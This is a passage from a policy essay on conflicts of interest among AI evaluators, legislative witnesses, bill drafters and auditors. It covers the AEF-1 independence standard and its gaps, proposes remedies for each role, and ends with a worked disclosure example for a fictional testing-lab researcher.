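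Critics worry more about METR's social and professional ties than about its income. Axios notes that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside if it followed the independence rules for accountants, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR.

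AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluate models. That is a fair reason to hire them, but not a reason to let someone evaluate a company while discussing a job there.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, has tried to define independence in a standard called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes its main conditions: the developer must not control the evaluator organizationally or financially, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist also covers whether anyone on the evaluation team currently works for the developer or a direct competitor.

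Bak-Coleman compares AEF-1 with rules in medicine and science and finds several gaps:

- The question about employment covers current jobs, but not recent ones, past consulting or pending offers. The journal PNAS asks authors about the previous 48 months.
- A competitor of the developer could control the evaluator, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares that the competitor owned.
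- The evaluator's donors can own undisclosed stakes in AI companies.
- The developer can reward a favorable evaluation by granting access for the next one.

Bak-Coleman gives real examples of the first two. One member of METR's team was in talks about a job at Anthropic while assessing the company, and the checklist still correctly recorded that nobody on the team worked there. He cites METR's disclosure section, so METR told readers more than the checklist required. In the other example, OpenAI announced Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025, and if it still owns a stake, it part-owns a firm that assesses its main rival. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

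It would be easy to write rules that close most of these gaps. Section 208 already covers job negotiations, and a standard for auditors could copy its wording. Dependence on future access is harder to address because disclosing it doesn't remove it. Access would have to come from a law or a long-term contract that the developer can't end after an unfavorable report.

### Matching remedies to roles

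The remedies suit some roles much better than others. A witness speaks in public for an hour and others can respond, while someone who drafts a bill or sits on a committee for years has more influence and less scrutiny. The table shows which remedy the evidence best supports for each role.

| Role | Remedy | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Witness | Early declaration delivered by committee staff, plus a second witness | Moderate that it reduces pressure, weak that it improves decisions |
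| Bill drafter | Divestment before drafting starts, and a published draft that names its authors | Weak and indirect |
| Seconded staff member | Pay from a common pool, and recusal from the funder's own business | Weak |
| Standing committee member | Divestment on appointment, recusal for remaining interests, few waivers | Moderate that votes are biased, weak that the remedy improves results |
| Paid auditor | Independent payment, with repeated tests | Strong for pollution audits, untested in AI |

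The main objection to fuller declarations by witnesses is that opponents will use them against the witnesses. A hostile committee member could bring up a small grant to avoid discussing the evidence. OpenAI's subpoena to Encode shows how far a dispute over funding can go. Committees can limit the damage by asking every witness the same questions, including those who work for companies, and by asking only about money and positions above a fixed threshold. Opponents will still exploit what they find, but a witness who keeps quiet about an interest that later comes out is likely to fare worse than one who declared it.

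Forcing witnesses to sell their shares would be excessive. Many would decline to testify, and the committee can get most of the protection it needs by also hearing from someone else.

Letting advisers draft bills has support in economic theory, because in Crawford and Sobel's model a legislator does better to let a slightly biased adviser write the rule than to act on the adviser's vague messages.

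The defense fails if the bias is large. At a bias of about 0.29, the legislator loses 0.083 by letting her write the rule, the same as if he ignored her, and he loses more if the bias is larger. He seldom knows how biased a drafter is. A real bill also has dozens of clauses, and a self-serving definition on page 30 is easier to miss than a rule that is slightly too strict. Selling shares makes a small bias more likely. The sale should come before the drafter studies the options, because in experiments by Gneezy and colleagues, people who knew about a commission from the start gave more biased advice.

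If the best expert won't divest, the legislature can't use her as a drafter, but it can still publish the draft and invite her to criticize it as a witness. Publication also exposes clauses that favor a drafter, as happened by accident with Anthropic's leaked bill.

A seconded staff member's conflict is harder to remove, because the interest is her salary. Instead of funding fellows directly, donors could pay into a common pool run by the legislature, which would choose the fellows and assign them to offices. The main support for this is the Gujarat trial, but the analogy is loose because a fellow's memo can't be rechecked the way a chimney reading can.

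The obvious objection is cost. Legislatures accept outside fellows partly because they can't afford enough technical staff, and some donors would give less if they couldn't choose whom to support. The legislature would then have to make up the difference or manage with fewer fellows. If it can do neither, it could keep the present arrangement but recuse fellows from matters that directly affect the funder, such as a tax on its assets or a contract for one of its grantees. Fellows recused from all AI policy couldn't do the work they were brought in to do.

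Members of standing committees should sell conflicting investments before they start, because they have time to do so and the FDA voting studies provide the best evidence that ties matter. Those studies don't show whether divestment would change anyone's vote, so members should also recuse themselves over any ties they keep.

The FDA meeting without a cardiologist shows that strict rules can deprive a committee of expertise. A committee can often still draw on a conflicted specialist by having them present evidence and answer questions in open session, then leave without voting. Some medical bodies are more lenient. Bak-Coleman notes that the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let a panelist with a tie to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on recommendations it affects. The voting studies can't show which approach is better.

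Governments can also cite conflicts of interest to remove a whole committee, as Kennedy did with the vaccine committee. A legislature can make this harder by setting the criteria before it appoints anyone, applying them to each member individually, and publishing the reason for each removal. Replacements must meet the same criteria.

The accord's structure could accommodate independent payment of auditors. The six companies could pay into a fund in proportion to their size, and a body they don't control could assign auditors and set fees, which would have to be high enough to cover careful work. A second team would repeat a sample of the tests.

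A pool doesn't add to the shortage of people qualified to audit frontier models, because companies need just as many auditors if they hire them directly. A better objection to a pool is that much of the work can't be repeated the way a chimney reading can. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Two competent, unbiased teams might disagree about whether a model is safe. Independent payment should therefore start with tests that produce a definite result, such as whether a model can break into a specified network. For broader judgments, the fund could commission two teams and publish both conclusions.

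### A worked example

Suppose a state committee is considering a bill that would require developers to have outsiders test their large AI models every year. The committee asks Lena Moss, a fictional researcher who runs a small nonprofit testing laboratory, to brief its members.

Moss has three relevant interests. She advises Northgate, an AI developer that opposes the bill, and will receive $400,000 of its stock if she stays until 2029. Northgate also pays her laboratory $300,000 a year to test its models. The Alder Fund, a foundation that campaigns for strict AI rules, grants the laboratory $225,000 a year.

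If Moss testified before a US House committee, she would have to disclose her post at Northgate but not the stock, the contract or the grant. She would not have to disclose anything in a private meeting.

Moss's stock is the largest sum involved, but it is probably not the strongest influence on her. If the bill cut Northgate's value by 2 percent, her stock would lose $8,000. If the bill brought her laboratory another contract like Northgate's, the laboratory would gain $300,000 a year. Not all of that would reach Moss, but her job depends on the laboratory's income. The existing contract also gives her a reason not to annoy Northgate before the contract comes up for renewal.

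A list of these organizations would leave members guessing which way she leans. The declaration should give the size of each interest and say what the bill could do to it:

> Lena Moss will brief the committee on May 12 about the AI testing bill. Northgate, an AI developer, will give her stock now worth $400,000 if she remains its adviser until 2029. The bill would probably lower the stock's value slightly. Northgate also pays her laboratory $300,000 a year for testing, which is 40 percent of the laboratory's income, and it can remove confidential information from published results. That contract ends in June and may be renewed. The bill could also bring the laboratory new customers. The Alder Fund, which supports strict AI rules, provides another 30 percent of the laboratory's income through a grant that ends in December and may be renewed. Moss is not discussing a job with any AI company.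 Neither Northgate nor the Alder Fund has seen or approved her testimony. The committee should seek a second opinion on how often developers must test and who may carry out the tests, because those clauses affect her laboratory most.

The clerk should send Moss the questions with the invitation, while she can still decline a renewal or the briefing. Moss supplies the facts, and the clerk or a staff analyst writes the sentences about the bill's likely effects, because Moss may underestimate how much they influence her. The clerk then sends the declaration to members two days before the briefing.

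Moss would know that members had read it, so the committee shouldn't expect the full benefit that secret third-party disclosure had in the dice experiments. Members should also discuss what she said only after she has left.

Moss can't sell stock she doesn't yet own, but she could forfeit it by resigning from Northgate. This might make her advice in a single briefing worse. The stock gives her a reason to oppose the bill, while new customers and the grant give her reasons to support it. Suppose the stock shifts her preferred rule by −0.03 on the scale from 0 to 1 and everything else shifts it by +0.13, so her overall bias is 0.10. Without the stock, her bias would be 0.13, and in Crawford and Sobel's model the uncertainty left after her advice would rise from 0.031 to 0.038. Legislators would probably trust her more after such a large sacrifice, even though her advice would be more slanted.

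The numbers are invented, and the committee couldn't measure such shifts in practice. But an adviser with interests on both sides shouldn't get credit for giving up one interest until someone has asked which others remain.

If the committee wanted Moss to draft the testing clause, she should give up more. She should resign from Northgate and forfeit the stock, and her laboratory should agree not to take any work created by the bill for a fixed period, perhaps three years. If the laboratory can't afford that, someone else should draft the clause. The laboratory can keep the grant in either case, because losing 30 percent of its income could close it, and Moss may well have held her views on AI risk before Alder funded her.

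The committee can also choose its questions for the briefing with Moss's interests in mind. She is a good person to ask which of two tests catches more dangerous behavior, provided her laboratory sells neither, but a poor choice to decide whether the law should require tests every year or every four months.

The second adviser should answer that question at the same session. Ideally this person would have no income from AI developers, testing firms or the Alder Fund. An engineer who has run aviation safety inspections might qualify. They would know less than Moss about AI models but more about how often inspections find problems and how inspectors become too close to the companies they inspect. If the committee can find only someone with an opposing interest, such as the head of a small developer that would have to pay for the tests, it should circulate a declaration for that person too.
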